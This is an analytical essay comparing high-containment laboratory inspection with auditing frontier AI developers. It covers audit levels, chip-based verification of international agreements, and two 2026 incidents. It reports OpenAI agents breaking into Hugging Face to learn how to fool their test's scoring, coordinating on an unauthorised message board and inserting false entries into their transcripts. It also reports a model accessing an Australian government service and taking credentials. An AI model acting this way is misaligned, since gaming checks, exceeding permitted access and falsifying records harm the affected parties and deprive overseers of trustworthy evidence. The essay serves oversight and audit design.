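The costs are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues wrote that level 1 was already achievable and that level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 with some investment. They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible and might be ready in 2027 at the earliest. They recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers.

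A select agent inspection most resembles level 2, because inspectors mostly assume that nobody is systematically deceiving them. Dishonest laboratories can exploit that assumption, but regulators have found it workable for decades.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose that their pay should not depend on the findings and that lead auditors should own no shares in the company. People who move between auditors and AI companies should wait before working on audits of their former employer. Brundage and colleagues also want to stop auditors depending financially on the companies they audit, which led to false pollution reports in Gujarat. They hoped for progress on this by the end of 2026. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

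If a company refuses access without good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would do better by refusing than by cooperating.

### Verifying agreements between countries

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would need stronger checks, since a state has far more resources for cheating than a company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Its methods mostly rely on tracking the specialised chips that AI requires, because few companies make them and they are easier to track than software.

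| Method | What it would check | Readiness in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres, with chip counts and cameras | Where the chips are | Ready, if governments allow the visits |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Many kinds of claim | Ready |
| Limits on data flowing in and out of a group of chips | That the group cannot join a large training run | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
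| Chips that report their own location | Where the chips are | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Re-running a sample of past work | That a data centre's account of its activity is true | Needs a computing site that both sides trust |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | What the chip is doing | One version might take less than two years to design and test |
| A sealed computing environment for tests | That inspectors tested the right model | Simple versions close; may not withstand attack by a state |

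Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. There has been some progress on sealed environments, which let two parties run a test without seeing each other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it involved only small systems not in commercial use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still considered level 4, which includes hardware checks, infeasible.

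Several of these methods would support "compute accounting", which works much like weighing plutonium. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 2 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 6 million of those hours, the remaining 1.2 million are too few for a banned run.

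However, two such data centres could combine their unexplained hours to reach 2.4 million, which is enough for the run. One data centre could reach the same total by spreading the run over two months. Inspectors would therefore have to know about every site and add up the unexplained hours across sites and over time.

Compute accounting works because chips, like plutonium, do not multiply. But a trained model is more like a pathogen, because anyone with one copy can make more. Compute accounting could show that nobody trained a forbidden model, but it would be much less useful for finding a stolen copy, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

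### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how slowly OpenAI discovered its role. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that its agents were responsible.

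OpenAI then invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. They spoke in depth with nine researchers. They received about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

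The investigators used this material to confirm that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The transcripts also suggested that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many people had thought they wanted to steal the answers.

The investigators also tested whether their evidence was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion, and later a much larger set covering agents that had used the board. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A laboratory inspector does something similar by taking vials from a freezer and looking for them on the inventory.

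This check can catch careless omissions. OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so the check would be weaker if the company had removed the same episode from both. The investigators saw no sign that it had.

The investigators could not be sure that every transcript was accurate, because the agents could alter the transcripts, whereas bacteria cannot alter a laboratory's logbook. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that the agents had created. The false entries they found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

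The investigators also had too much evidence to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word). If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, one person reading full time would need about 65 years to finish them. The investigators therefore relied on AI agents to read them and checked what they could by hand. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that they had given a misleading account. Using a rival company's model would avoid this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have to let it read confidential records.

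OpenAI had set the dates and agreed the questions in advance. The investigators could not assess its safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or its plans to prevent another. They also did not cover the agents' unauthorised message boards during training, which had existed since May. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and that checking it was outside their remit. A laboratory inspector would have a similar problem if they could examine a spill but not ask why the alarm had failed.

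OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report. The investigators had the right to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation they could accept, and they reported that it had not. The only removal they described was of information about how the company had trained and used the main model.

METR wants much deeper access for a full investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce its behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, investigators could not run the main model, which the company said was unavailable even to its own researchers.

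A commenter on a forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents and has the legal power to demand evidence. The comparison is fair for a serious incident, though the narrower inquiry produced public findings within about six weeks of the attack.

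### What the Medicare breach shows about self-reporting

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. On 19 June, Australian time, the model gained unauthorised access to a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

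OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents the Australian government released in November, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company told Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived.

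Services Australia took the service offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. Until then, someone with worse intentions could have used the weakness. Some of the later delay was on the government's side, since the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until 19 September.

OpenAI's first account was also wrong on one point. In its email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in late September it said publicly that the model had retrieved some. By then, a briefing for the responsible minister had repeated the first version and called the incident "low impact". Nothing published shows that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, and early reports of an accident often contain errors. But the government had to make its first decisions using an account from the organisation responsible for the breach.

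OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

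Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have become known without the company's email. Self-reporting worked in that sense, but heavy fines could discourage companies from reporting their own breaches, as they could discourage laboratories.

Australia is considering a legal duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome. A short deadline would address the 29 days between the record of the incident and the email, but not the previous 54 days unless the law also required companies to monitor their agents and review the records promptly. A reporting duty also does not guarantee a report. Texas A&M University had to report its *Brucella* infection immediately but took more than a year.

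The wider review shows how much evidence a developer may hold without having examined it. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records, with tests going back to November 2025, and had notified more than 100 organisations by October. The company said the search was costing more than $500,000 a day, so two days cost about as much as the lowest estimate for a level 2 audit. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had looked for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none. Parliament had no independent search to compare this with, though the claim may well be true.

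### Point by point

| Point | High-containment laboratories | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | The United States registers holders of select agents, but not every laboratory | No general register of unreleased models or copies of their weights |
| Physical sites | Inspectors can examine rooms, filters and freezers | Inspectors can count chips, but cannot see what they are computing |
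| Logs | Partly handwritten, and silent about many accidents | Mostly automatic, but enormous and open to alteration |
| Undeclared work | Almost invisible without a tip | Large training runs need many chips; a copied model needs far fewer |
| Speed of change | Buildings and organisms change slowly | A company can change a model within days |
| Trade secrets | Government inspectors see them; the public mostly does not | Companies fear leaks to rivals and restrict what evaluators publish |
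| Qualified inspectors | Few, but with public employers and training | Few, and many experts own shares in AI companies |
| Agreed standards | Detailed regulations and checklists | No accepted criteria detailed enough for an audit |

Computer activity is easier to check than laboratory work in one respect, because a machine can record it automatically. OpenAI could find a breach from June by searching its logs in August, whereas an inspector cannot go back to see how a technician removed a glove. Records also allow an auditor to replay events. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare breach and alerted staff, and an auditor could test this by feeding the June records into the monitoring system.

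The speed at which AI systems change causes more trouble. Laboratories need the select agent regulator's approval before they change their registered work, but a developer may change a model's training, filters or tools so often that requiring prior approval each time would stop most work. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest reviewing management once or twice a year, examining major events such as a release when they happen, and monitoring fast-changing systems automatically. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed. This approach seems workable, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

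A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as laboratory staff may when an inspector is present. But an auditor can run exact copies of a model thousands of times, in situations that look like ordinary use. This helps only if the model doesn't recognize them as tests, and a more capable model may be better at recognizing them.

Trade secrets are probably the easiest problem to manage. Companies already let financial auditors and potential buyers examine confidential information under strict contracts. AI auditors could work on company premises and give a full report to the board or a regulator, with a shorter version for the public.

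The shortage of inspectors would last longer. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. An auditor with five clients, all frontier developers, would get at least 20% of its income from one of them. It would need either other kinds of work or a higher limit. A public inspectorate would avoid this dependence on clients' fees but would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

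A register would be a cheaper first step, as it would for unregulated laboratories. Each developer could tell a regulator which powerful models it has, including unreleased ones, who is responsible for them, and which can access the internet. Auditors could use the register to see which models to ask about. A dishonest company could leave a model off the list, but the omission would itself be a breach that auditors could prove.

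### Inspecting before the science is settled

The comparison with laboratories may be misleading because scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand AI. An inspector who finds a torn filter at a BSL-3 laboratory knows roughly what could escape and whom it could infect, but an AI auditor who finds that a company skipped a test may not know whether the test would have revealed anything. The auditor could also certify that a company followed a procedure that was in fact useless. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, and that even if inspectors can prove they have the right model, they may be unable to verify many of its important properties.

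This is a good objection to using an audit as proof that a model is safe, but a weaker one to auditing at all. Even before scientists agree on the best procedures, an inspector can establish whether a company followed its stated ones. Dated records show whether the company ran the test before it released the model, whether anyone was watching the agents, and how soon the company warned the people affected. Those were the important questions in both of the 2026 incidents. An auditor would not have needed a theory of how the models reason to discover that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert staff in July.

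Laboratory inspection also began with incomplete science, and some biosafety rules still have little evidence behind them. Checking whether people follow a rule can help improve it, because researchers can use accident records to learn whether a precaution works only if they know who took it.

But a laboratory can keep honest records of a procedure that does not work, as Dugway did. An AI company could likewise run every promised test and truthfully report that its model passed, when the tests cannot detect the danger. An auditor who only reads the results will miss this, so auditors need the right to design their own tests. They should also report separately whether the company followed its procedure and whether they have evidence that the procedure works.
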